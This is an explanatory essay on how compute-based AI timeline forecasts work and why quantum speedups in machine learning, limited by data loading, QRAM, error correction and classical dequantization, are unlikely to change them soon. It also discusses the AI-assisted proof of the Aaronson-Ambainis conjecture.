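# When should theoretical results that need unavailable hardware change AI timelines?

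## How training cost enters AI timelines, and what a hardware-dependent result claims

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability, such as doing the whole job of a human AI researcher. Many forecasters build their timelines on training cost, which is the money, computation and energy needed to train a model to a given level of performance. When training cost falls, the same budget can produce a more capable model, and the expected date moves closer. So far the savings have come from faster versions of familiar chips and better algorithms that run on them.

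Some research results are hardware-dependent, meaning that the benefit they describe appears only on a machine or component that does not yet exist at the required scale. For example, some theorists have proved that a large quantum computer could learn from data with far less time or memory than existing computers, and some chip designers have estimated from simulations that unconventional analog circuits would use far less energy.

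*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small quantum computer can sort huge datasets into categories, while any classical (ordinary) machine needs exponentially more memory to predict as well. Training an AI system also involves learning from huge datasets. Whether someone who expected human-level AI in 2032 should now say 2031 depends on which quantity in the forecast the result would change, and on how much has to happen before it could change it.

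### From spending to a date

Compute-based forecasts start by dividing spending on AI computing by the price per unit, which gives the amount of computation available. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress whose authors now publish as the AI Futures Project. His unit is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. He projects that yearly data-centre spending will rise from $110 billion in 2023 to $1 trillion in 2027, about ninefold, while the full cost of owning one H100's worth of computing falls from $50,000 to $15,000, a factor of 3.3. Together, these changes mean a year's spending would buy about thirty times as much computing, which matches his projected rise in chip output from 2 million H100-equivalents a year to 60 million.

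Better algorithms then make each operation go further. Forecasters fold them in through effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. With S for spending on training, c for the cost of one operation and A for the algorithmic gain:

effective compute = (S / c) × A

If a company trains with 3.4 times as much computation as a year ago, and its algorithms need a third as many operations for the same result, its effective compute has grown about tenfold.

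The next step converts effective compute into capability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and assume that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026, AI Futures Project put the current level at 161 points and the growth rate at 15 points a year. Because the relation is logarithmic, a one-off saving of a given size brings a milestone forward by a fixed amount of time, which is shorter when effective compute is growing faster.

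The remaining choice is which score counts as arrival, and here the newest forecasts rely on trends outside hardware. Kokotajlo's simplest method uses three estimates he made in August: that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the speed-up's excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would mean an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give it up. Going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. Chip prices enter this calculation only through the assumption that the trend continues. AI Futures Project also has growing doubts about treating training compute as a single number that determines capability.

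### How fast the inputs are growing

In April 2025, Dean projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and chip production growing 1.65-fold each year. He projected 3.4-fold annual growth for the leading company because its share of the total would also grow. After 2027, he expected limits on chip fabrication to slow the growth of production to about 1.25-fold a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expect growth in training compute to slow.

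Algorithmic gains are harder to estimate precisely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold gain per year. Their interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold.

The rate has probably changed since. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its main finding, quoted in the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did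 not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Data from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show a sharper change in trend. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. OpenAI's explanation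 differs from the one METR gave for Anthropic. The Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that the company mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and automation only in part.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses two objections to the measure. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Mowshowitz also points out that the curve barely moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models improved a good deal over those almost three years through later stages of training.

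So nobody outside these companies can estimate the current growth of effective compute very precisely. Even METR, which had inside access, gave an interval whose upper end is nearly twice its lower end. A modest reduction in the compute needed for one part of training would be too small to detect within that range.

### Current forecasts and the hardware behind them

METR's report led some forecasters to shorten their timelines within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone an even chance before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also infer from METR's figures that AI is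 already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of that by November below 4 per cent. Earlier in the year, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

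Forecast dates depend on the milestone and the method. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI that could automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They project the superhuman researcher for mid-2028 when they extend the trend in how much AI staff say the technology speeds up their work, and for late 2027 when they extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks.

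In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the forecasts of fast AI progress. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that the gap between forecast and practice has been widening.

Dean's forecast assumes conventional hardware. He counts a chip as AI-relevant only if it reaches about a quarter of the H100's performance on two measures of processing power, so a quantum processor would count as zero. He projects efficiency gains by extending a historical trend in GPUs, the parallel processors that run most AI, and his bottlenecks are chip packaging and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. A forecaster who expects a new kind of machine has to add its effects to the forecast separately.

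The arrival date of that machine matters as much as its power. In August Halstead put 60 per cent on an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. On those numbers, a quantum computer that first trains useful models in 2035 could change only the last 20 per cent of his distribution, however fast it is, and would not change his median.

### What a quantum computer does with data

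A classical computer stores bits, each 0 or 1, while a quantum computer stores qubits, each of which can be in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, a combination of 0 and 1 with weights called amplitudes. Measuring a qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the superposition. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so 40 qubits have about a trillion. Quantum algorithms make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up before measurement.

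The trillion amplitudes can't store much ordinary data, though. Measuring 40 qubits gives 40 bits, and a theorem called Holevo's bound rules out storing more than n classical bits in n qubits. Readout, the step of getting ordinary numbers out of the quantum state, is therefore easier when the answer is short. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* that recovering all N entries of a solution often takes on the order of N extra steps. A trained neural network is a very long answer, since a language model such as DeepSeek-V3 has about 685 billion parameters.

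Loading data into a quantum computer is as hard as reading it out. State preparation, which puts the qubits into a state that encodes the input, requires accessing every number at least once if the data is arbitrary. Many algorithms avoid this in theory by assuming QRAM (quantum random access memory), a proposed device that looks up many stored items in superposition. It would turn Σ αⱼ|j⟩|0⟩ into Σ αⱼ|j⟩|mⱼ⟩, where mⱼ is the item at address j. In the best-known design, each lookup activates only a few gates, but the total number of gates is proportional to the size of the database. Correcting errors in all of them would take time proportional to that size, so lookups would no longer be fast. Zhao and colleagues add that the classical processors needed to run a QRAM could often solve the original task themselves.

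Theorists often measure an algorithm by the number of oracle queries it makes instead of the seconds it takes. An oracle is an idealised subroutine that gives an algorithm access to its input, and each use counts as one step no matter how much work it takes to implement. Suppose a quantum algorithm needs ten queries where a classical one needs a million. The quantum algorithm has a real mathematical advantage, but if each of its queries takes a million operations and each classical query takes one, the quantum computer does ten times as much work.

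All of this assumes reliable qubits, but a physical qubit, one hardware unit such as a small superconducting circuit, makes an error in roughly one in a hundred to one in a thousand operations. Error correction spreads one reliable logical qubit over many physical ones and keeps checking them for faults. With the surface code, the leading scheme for superconducting machines, this works only when the physical error rate is below about 1 per cent. Under the relation Gundlach and colleagues use, achieving one logical error in 10¹⁸ operations with a physical error rate of one in a thousand takes about 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, so 60 logical qubits would need about 240,000 physical ones.

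### Which resource, and at what problem size

Papers in this field claim savings in several resources, not all of which lower the price of training. Saving time, measured in operations or seconds, comes closest to what the forecasts track, because it lowers the cost of reaching a given result. Saving samples means learning from fewer examples, which helps where data is scarce.

Using less memory, known as a space advantage, does not necessarily make a computation faster. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory to hold the dataset has a running time comparable to a quantum computer's as problems grow, and may be quicker in practice because its gates are faster. An AI company with large amounts of memory in its data centres may well already own such a machine.

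Dean projected that an H100-equivalent in 2026 would cost $20,000 to own and draw 700 watts. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $490 a year, or roughly $2,000 over four years. A chip that used no electricity would therefore save about a tenth of the cost. The saving could be worth much more if power were the scarce input, because using less power per chip would let a company run more chips.

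Whether a theoretical speedup helps in practice also depends on problem size. Most proofs concern asymptotic complexity, which describes how the required computation grows as the problem size N becomes large, and they leave out constant factors. O(N) means growth in proportion to N, and O(√N) means growth in proportion to its square root. Suppose a classical method needs N steps and a quantum method needs √N steps, but each quantum step takes a thousand times longer. At N = 100, the classical method takes 100 units of time and the quantum method takes 10,000. At N = 10,000, they take 10,000 and 100,000 units. The break-even size is N = 1,000,000, above which the quantum method is faster. If nobody ever has a problem with more than 100,000 items, the quantum method is always slower despite its better growth rate.

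Real machines are much further apart than that. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 10⁵ logical operations on a superconducting quantum computer and about 10¹⁸ operations on an H100, a slowdown of 10¹³. Setting 10¹³ × √N equal to N gives a break-even size of 10²⁶. At that size the quantum computer needs 10¹³ operations, which take about three years at 10⁵ a second. The estimate is crude because it takes the quantum price from the rental of small present-day processors, and nobody yet sells time on a large error-corrected machine. But even if the true slowdown were a hundred times smaller, the break-even size would still be 10²².

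With an exponential speedup, where the quantum method needs only log₂N steps, the same slowdown of 10¹³ puts break-even at a much smaller N, near 5 × 10¹⁴. That is about 50 times the roughly 10¹³ tokens, or word fragments, in the datasets for large language models, so it may be reachable. Forecasters therefore have good reason to read claims of exponential speedups carefully and spend less time on square-root ones.

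### The links between a theorem and a date

For a hardware-dependent result to shorten a timeline, five things have to hold.

1. The machine exists, at the scale the result needs and early enough to matter. For anyone whose median falls in 2027 or 2028, very little time is left.

2. The data can get in and the answer can get out at a tolerable price. The figure to look for is the end-to-end cost, which includes data loading, error correction and readout. A count of oracle queries leaves most of that out.

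3. No classical method catches up. Sometimes researchers find a classical algorithm that matches a claimed quantum speedup up to a polynomial factor, given comparable access to the input. They call this dequantization. GPUs also keep improving in the meantime. A proven lower bound on classical memory, such as the one from Zhao and colleagues, does shut out cleverer algorithms that use less memory, but it cannot stop anyone from buying more.

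4. The task is a large part of frontier training, the training of the most capable models. If it accounts for 5 per cent of the cost, then doing it instantly and for free saves 5 per cent. The proof by Zhao and colleagues covers linear systems, classification and dimension reduction, and the step from those to training a large language model is one that somebody would still have to take.

5. The saving is large beside ordinary progress. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, halving the cost of training is worth under four months of it.

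A new theorem is usually evidence about the second or third of these, and the others limit how much it can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a suitable machine a 2 per cent chance of existing by 2035. Even if a proof settled every mathematical doubt about what that machine could do, the chance that the machine speeds up AI by 2035 would still be at most 2 per cent.

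## Quantum linear algebra: an exponential speedup, its input assumptions, and the classical algorithms that matched it

Many machine-learning methods work mainly by solving large systems of linear equations, so a quantum algorithm that solves them very fast looked like a way to make learning much faster. In *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008) presented an algorithm whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. Other researchers soon used it to build quantum algorithms for classification, clustering and similar tasks. Most of the argument since then has been about how hard it is to load the data into the quantum computer, and whether an ordinary computer with equally convenient access to the data could do as well.

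### How the algorithm works

A linear system has the form Ax = b, where A is an N × N table of known numbers, b is a list of N known numbers and x is the list of N unknowns. A classical computer needs at least on the order of N steps, because writing out x takes that long. Harrow and colleagues' algorithm avoids writing x out. It takes b as one quantum state and returns x as another, and each state needs only about log₂N qubits, so 30 qubits are enough for a billion unknowns.

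Three other quantities affect the running time. The sparsity s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A. The condition number κ is the ratio of A's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and a large κ means A is close to having no inverse. The precision ε is the error the user will accept in the output state.

The method relies on eigenvectors, the directions in which A only stretches or shrinks a vector, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. Along an eigenvector, solving the system just means dividing by λ. The algorithm does all N divisions at once:

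1. Prepare the state |b⟩ = Σ bᵢ|i⟩, whose amplitudes are the entries of b. In terms of A's eigenvectors uⱼ, the same state is Σ βⱼ|uⱼ⟩.
2. Let the qubits evolve as though A described the energy of a physical system, for a superposition of different lengths of time. The part of the state along each eigenvector rotates at a speed that depends on its eigenvalue.
3. Convert those speeds into numbers in a second register, using a standard routine called phase estimation. The state is now close to Σ βⱼ|uⱼ⟩|λⱼ⟩.
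4. Add one more qubit and rotate it so that its |1⟩ part has amplitude C/λⱼ, where C is a constant of about 1/κ. Then run the phase estimation backwards to clear the second register.
5. Measure the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining qubits hold Σ (βⱼ/λⱼ)|uⱼ⟩, rescaled to unit length, which is the solution |x⟩. If the result is 0, the attempt has failed.

For example, a system with two unknowns might have eigenvalues 1 and ½, so that κ = 2, and a vector b with components 0.6 and 0.8 along the two eigenvectors. Dividing by the eigenvalues gives x = (0.6, 1.6). In the quantum version C is ½, so the |1⟩ part of the extra qubit gets amplitude 0.5 for the first eigenvector and 1 for the second. The attempt succeeds with probability (0.5 × 0.6)² + (1 × 0.8)² = 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.73. If it succeeds, it leaves a state proportional to (0.3, 0.8), which has the same direction as x.

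The running time follows from these steps. Evolving under A for a time t costs about log(N) × s² × t, and phase estimation needs t to be about κ/ε to reach precision ε. The chance of success in the last step can be as low as about 1/κ², but a technique called amplitude amplification gets a success in about κ repetitions where plain retrying would need κ². Multiplying these together gives

running time ≈ log(N) × s² × κ² / ε

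Harrow and colleagues compare this with the conjugate gradient method, one of the best general classical solvers, which takes about N × s × √κ × log(1/ε) steps when all the eigenvalues are positive. With a billion unknowns, ten nonzero entries per row, κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out constant factors, the quantum algorithm takes 3 billion steps and the classical one about 460 billion. If κ rises to 10,000, the classical method takes fewer steps, 4.6 trillion against 30 trillion. Each quantum step also requires far more resources than a classical one.

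Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence*, replaced the factor 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε) by avoiding phase estimation. This improvement applies to preparing the state |x⟩. Getting a number from that state still requires measuring many copies, and ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many measurements, or about ten times the work with the best quantum estimation methods.

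Harrow and colleagues also gave a reason to think that no classical algorithm could match theirs in general. They showed how to turn any quantum circuit of T gates into a sparse matrix with a condition number of about T, such that inverting the matrix amounts to running the circuit. A classical solver as fast as theirs could therefore simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which few theorists believe is possible. But the circuit is a short description of its matrix, and a computer can use it to work out any entry when needed. A table of training data has no such description, so its numbers must be loaded, which makes the speedup much harder to keep.

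### The fine print

In *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms: Read the Fine Print*, a 2015 commentary for Nature Physics, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson examined how hard it is to get a real exponential speedup from these algorithms. He identified four conditions for such a speedup, all of which the original paper also states.

The computer has to prepare |b⟩ quickly. Harrow and colleagues point to a known procedure that works when a formula gives both the entries of b and the sums of their squares over any range. That covers some problems in physics and engineering, where b might describe a smooth force on a structure, but not problems where b is a list of a billion arbitrary measurements.

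It also needs quick access to A. The standard version assumes that, given a row number, the computer can produce that row's few nonzero entries in about s steps. For a full table of data, s equals N, so the factor s² grows as fast as the number of entries in the table. Some non-sparse matrices have other structure that makes them easy to simulate, but a user has to know that theirs does.

The condition number κ must also stay small. For an exponential speedup, it can grow only as a power of log N, and in many practical systems it grows much faster. Harrow and colleagues offer two partial remedies. The algorithm can invert only the well-behaved part of the matrix and flag the rest, or it can use a preconditioner, a second matrix that turns the system into an easier one with the same solution. They also show that a substantially better dependence on κ would let quantum computers solve every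 problem that a classical computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, which theorists consider highly unlikely.

Finally, the user has to settle for a small amount of information about x, because reading out every entry would undo the speedup. The state can efficiently provide a sample, where index i comes up with probability proportional to xᵢ², or an estimate of an average. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) explains that if every unknown is 1 or −1, the state can be used to estimate what fraction are −1. Harrow and colleagues suggest comparing the long-run behaviour of two random processes by testing whether their solution states are similar.

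A user needs to meet all four conditions at once. The same conditions apply to algorithms that use the linear solver, including those for data fitting and machine learning. According to the overview *Quantum algorithms* (2015), all of these start with a quantum state and produce a quantum state. But someone training a neural network starts with files on a disk and wants a file of weights at the end. Several proposed quantum training algorithms use linear solvers, so they have the same mismatch.

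### What loading does to the speedup

Suppose b is a list of a billion stored numbers and everything else is as favourable as possible. A formula gives the entries of A, which has ten nonzero entries per row and a condition number of 10. The user wants one average to within 0.1.

One successful run of the quantum algorithm takes about 30 × 100 × 100 × 10 = 3 million steps, assuming that preparing |b⟩ takes no steps. Measuring destroys the state, so each measurement needs a new run. Estimating an average to within 0.1 this way takes about a hundred runs, or 300 million steps in total. The classical solver needs about 73 billion steps, roughly 240 times as many, and this ratio grows each time the problem doubles in size.

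Now suppose the quantum computer loads the list one number at a time. Preparing |b⟩ once takes a billion steps. Amplitude amplification needs the state about ten times for each successful run, and there are a hundred runs, so loading alone takes a trillion steps. This makes the quantum computer about 14 times slower than the classical solver, even if each of its steps is as fast and cheap as a classical step.

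A cleverer scheme could reduce the number of repetitions, but the computer would still have to load a billion numbers. With loading included, the quantum and classical methods both take time proportional to N, so the exponential speedup disappears. If the entries of A also came from a database, the computer would have to load another ten billion numbers.

### QRAM and the machine around it

The obvious solution is to load the data once and use it many times. QRAM, a proposed memory that looks up many items in superposition, would allow this. Filling it takes N steps, as with any memory, but each later lookup would take only about log N, and thousands of computations could use the same loaded data. In *Quantum linear systems algorithms*, Dervovic, Herbster and colleagues (2018) call loading data through quantum RAM an important question and treat it alongside the solver.

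Samuel Jaques and Arthur Rattew's 2023 paper *QRAM: A Survey and Critique* distinguishes active QRAM, which needs outside control for every lookup, from passive QRAM, which would run by itself once a lookup had begun. Any error-corrected QRAM is active, because error correction requires constantly measuring and adjusting every part of the device. A fast lookup over a billion items needs on the order of a billion logical qubits, or about 4 trillion physical qubits at the earlier example's rate of roughly 4,000 per logical qubit.

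Their main objection to active QRAM, which Zhao and colleagues also raise, is that the classical control hardware could do the task itself. A billion memory cells need, in effect, a billion small processors. In the example above, each processor could take one row of A, do its ten multiplications and then spend about 30 steps combining its result with the others. The classical solver needs seven or eight such rounds, or about 300 steps, while a single quantum run takes 3 million. This ignores the time signals take to cross such a large machine, but a QRAM of the same size has that delay too.

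A passive QRAM would avoid the objection. Ordinary memory chips are nearly passive, since reading one cell takes almost no energy in the millions of others. Jaques and Rattew found a shortcoming in every passive proposal they examined, and concluded that existing designs are unlikely to produce a passive QRAM that needs few resources and keeps working as it grows. They still see uses for circuit-based QRAM, particularly in algorithms that need only a modest table.

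Defenders of QRAM rely on its best-known design, the bucket brigade, in which each lookup activates only the few gates along one path through a branching tree. In their 2021 paper *Resilience of Quantum Random Access Memory to Generic Noise*, Connor Hann and colleagues argued that such a device tolerates faults far better than its size suggests, because errors in idle branches mostly don't affect the lookup. By their analysis, the error in a lookup grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of stored items. For a billion items that factor is about 900, so if components failed once in a million operations, a lookup would fail about once in a thousand.

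Such a memory would be remarkable, and it might not need full error correction. But an algorithm that makes a million lookups could not use it as it stands, because the computation would go wrong about a thousand times. QRAM's defenders have shown that noise alone does not rule it out, but they have yet to show that anyone can build one with a billion cells for less than a billion cheap processors would cost.

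In a forecast, QRAM is best treated as a second unbuilt machine with its own probability. Someone who gives a large error-corrected quantum computer a 20 per cent chance by some date, and an affordable QRAM a 10 per cent chance if that computer exists, should give a 2 per cent chance that algorithms needing both can be run by then. Methods that load data without QRAM, such as the quantum oracle sketching of Zhao and colleagues, are attractive partly because they don't depend on the second probability.

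### A recommendation algorithm and its classical twin

An exponential speedup might not survive even if QRAM added no overhead. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, as Amazon and Netflix do. The data form a table of m users by n products, with most entries missing. The algorithm assumes that the full table has low rank, meaning roughly that a few patterns of taste explain most people's preferences. Given one user, it returns a sample of products that the user will probably like, in time that grows as a power of log m and log n.

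The quantum recommendation algorithm avoids two of the usual difficulties. A recommendation is a short answer, so it is easy to read out, and the company can store the data in a convenient form as purchases come in. In *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*, Aaronson called the algorithm arguably the strongest candidate at the time for an exponential quantum speedup on a real machine-learning problem.

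Aaronson also asked an undergraduate, Ewin Tang, to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum algorithm. This seemed obviously true to him because the quantum algorithm uses phase estimation, as does Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers. Tang tried for a year and failed, and eventually realized that a classical algorithm could match it. Tang published that algorithm in July 2018, and it also runs in time polynomial in log m and log n. Before publication, a group of experts that included Kerenidis and Prakash questioned Tang about it for four hours and came away thinking it was correct.

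Tang's algorithm exploits how the data are stored. Kerenidis and Prakash store each row of the table in a binary tree. The leaves hold the squares of the entries, and every node above them holds the sum of the two nodes below it. For the row (1, 2, 2, 4), the leaves hold 1, 4, 4 and 16, the two nodes above them hold 5 and 20, and the top node holds 25. A quantum computer with QRAM can follow all the branches down in superposition and prepare the state whose amplitudes are proportional to 1, 2, 2 and 4.

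A classical computer can walk down the same tree at random. It goes right at the top with probability 20/25 and right again with probability 16/20, so it reaches the last entry with probability 16/25. Measuring the quantum state gives the last entry with the same probability. For a row with a billion entries, the classical walk takes about 30 steps. So a tree that makes state preparation easy also lets a classical computer look up any entry and draw random samples in which large entries come up most often.

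Such samples are enough when the table has low rank. Tang's algorithm picks rows at random, favouring those with large entries, then picks columns in a similar way. This leaves a small table whose size does not depend on m or n. Adapting a method that Frieze, Kannan and Vempala published in 2004, the algorithm finds the main patterns in the small table and uses them to describe those in the full one. It can then draw a recommendation from the user's reconstructed row without writing that row out.

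This is called dequantization. It removed the exponential gap between the quantum algorithm and the best known classical one, but it did not make them equally fast. Aaronson notes that Tang's proven running time involves exponents of 33 and 24, and even 10 raised to the 24th power is a trillion trillion. He expected the algorithm to run much faster in practice than that guarantee, and the exponents to come down. A large polynomial advantage for the quantum version was therefore still possible in 2018, but it would have to outweigh the overhead of the QRAM and the slow quantum gates.

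Losing an exponential speedup to dequantization matters a great deal for a forecast, even if the hardware doesn't change. Gundlach and colleagues' costs imply a far larger break-even size for a square-root speedup than for an exponential one, and dequantization can move an algorithm from the smaller size towards the larger.

Tang's approach requires low-rank matrices, though. The matrices that Harrow and colleagues use to encode quantum circuits are sparse, well-conditioned and of full rank, and nobody expects classical sampling to match their algorithm's speed on these.

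### Principal component analysis, and data that start out quantum

Tang then applied the same idea to principal component analysis, a standard method that summarises data by finding the few directions in which it varies most. In a table of people's height, weight and shoe size, the leading direction would be something like overall body size. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of measurements varies together.

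In 2014 Seth Lloyd, Masoud Mohseni and Patrick Rebentrost proposed a quantum version. It assumes a machine that can supply many copies of a quantum state ρ whose mathematical description is the rescaled covariance matrix. A test state that interacts briefly with one fresh copy after another evolves as though ρ were the energy of a physical system. Phase estimation then gives the leading eigenvalues as numbers and the matching eigenvectors as quantum states. When a few directions dominate, the running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of measurements per person.

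If the data are ordinary numbers, however, preparing the copies of ρ means turning those numbers into quantum states quickly and repeatedly, which requires QRAM and a structure like the tree above. Tang gave a classical algorithm the sampling and lookup access that the same structure provides, and showed that it could find the leading directions with only a polynomial slowdown. The paper's title, *Quantum principal component analysis only achieves an exponential speedup because of its state preparation assumptions*, describes the result fairly.

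In their 2021 reply, *Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks*, Jordan Cotler, Hsin-Yuan Huang and Jarrod McClean accept the mathematics but question whether the comparison is always fair, because sampling and lookup access can be much more powerful than having copies of a quantum state. For example, if a state has a trillion amplitudes of equal size, a classical computer with lookup access can read any one of them, including its sign, in a single step. Someone with only copies of the state would have to measure about a trillion copies to see a given position come up once, and would still not learn the sign. Cotler and colleagues show that on some learning tasks, a classical algorithm with lookup access is exponentially faster than any quantum algorithm that receives only copies.

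When the data start out as quantum states, for example from a quantum sensor or a chemistry experiment, there is no tree of stored values for a classical algorithm to look up. A fair classical competitor gets only the results of measuring the states one by one, and a quantum algorithm can again have an exponential advantage over it.

Each side is right about its own kind of data, but AI training almost always uses classical data, such as text, images and code. Anyone who prepares quantum states from such data could give a classical computer sampling access to it with less work, so Tang's comparison is the right one for language models. The argument by Cotler and colleagues matters for models that learn from quantum experiments, which may be valuable to science but account for very little of what AI companies spend on training.

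### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

Researchers have dequantized algorithms one at a time, or at best one family at a time. A more general question is which problems allow an exponential quantum speedup. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that, for yes-or-no questions, such speedups need inputs with special structure. In November 2026 David Turturean of the company Physical Superintelligence posted *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, which credits the mathematics to AI models.

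The theorem concerns oracle queries, which here are reads of the input. A quantum algorithm in this setting makes T queries to a string of bits and then answers yes with some probability. Turturean's result implies that a classical algorithm can estimate that probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of possible inputs, using a number of queries polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/δ. On most inputs, the quantum algorithm therefore cannot use exponentially fewer reads than the classical one.

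A result from the 1990s shows that the probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes after T queries is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. A bit has high influence if flipping it tends to change the polynomial's value a lot. If some bit always has high influence, a classical algorithm can read that bit, fix its value, and repeat with the most influential remaining bit until the polynomial is nearly constant.

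Some functions have no influential bit. In a majority vote among a million bits, one vote almost never changes the outcome, yet the outcome is as variable as a coin toss. But majority has a high degree, so it takes many quantum queries. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that a polynomial of low degree d, with values between fixed bounds, can't behave like this. Turturean proves that some bit always has influence of at least

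c × Var^(5/2) / d⁶

where Var is the variance of the polynomial over random inputs and c is a small constant. Earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially with d. With ten queries the degree can be 20, and one such bound contains a factor of e⁸⁰, or about 5 × 10³⁴, where the new one has 20⁶, or 64 million.

To prove it, Turturean gives each input a weight for each bit, such that flipping any set of bits changes the polynomial by no more than the set's total weight. Earlier work had shown that weights adding up to a constant times d² are always enough. The new step is an inequality for functions that take only the values 0 and 1. It shows that some bit must be influential if the total weights are small both for typical inputs where the function is 0 and for typical inputs where it is 1. Turturean applies this to the function that is 1 when the polynomial exceeds a threshold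 and 0 otherwise, then combines the results over all thresholds.

As of mid-November 2026 the proof is a preprint, and the Czech site Root.cz noted in *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) that it had not been peer reviewed. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced an earlier proof in 2019 and later withdrew it. Aaronson had welcomed that proof in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* before studying it carefully.

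The evidence is much better this time. Turturean reports that Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, has verified the theorem on polynomials. The step from there to quantum algorithms comes from a 2014 paper by Aaronson and Ambainis. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), four researchers at MIT and Stanford, studied the proof and wrote a simplified account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. Four days after Turturean's preprint, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) published a partly different proof, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had worked on their approach for four months with ChatGPT's help but lacked one ingredient. Turturean's inequality supplied it, and they prove the case they need from scratch. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, which relays a TechCrunch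 report, Aaronson considers the proof correct, though he does not fully understand it.

Turturean chose the problem and built the system that ran the AI models. The models produced a complete proof on the third day of the run and later strengthened the bound twice. Those three days are direct evidence of what current AI can do in mathematical research, so an AI forecaster can probably learn more from them than from the theorem.

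The theorem leaves a lot of room for quantum computers. It doesn't rule out the speedup from Shor's algorithm, because that algorithm works on periodic inputs, which are a minute fraction of all possible ones. It also doesn't cover search problems, which ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. Blanc and colleagues point to a search problem by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry that a quantum algorithm solves with polynomially many queries to a random function, while every classical algorithm needs exponentially many. Swayne (2026) stresses in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the theorem limits reads of the input and gives no general bound on total computing time.

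The proven bounds also allow polynomial speedups, including enormous ones. Turturean's explicit limit on the number of classical queries is (4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴δ⁸), which is about 7 × 10³⁴ for a quantum algorithm with ten queries, an error of 0.1 and exceptions on a tenth of inputs. A classical computer can always read the whole input, so this limit is informative only for inputs longer than 7 × 10³⁴ bits, far more than all the data in the world. Huffstutler and colleagues get a much smaller bound for a closely related version of the problem, in which the quantum algorithm only has to work on a given fraction of inputs. With ten queries, a fraction of one tenth and a tenth of the answers wrong, their bound is about 10¹⁰ times a constant they do not calculate. The number of classical queries actually needed may be lower still.

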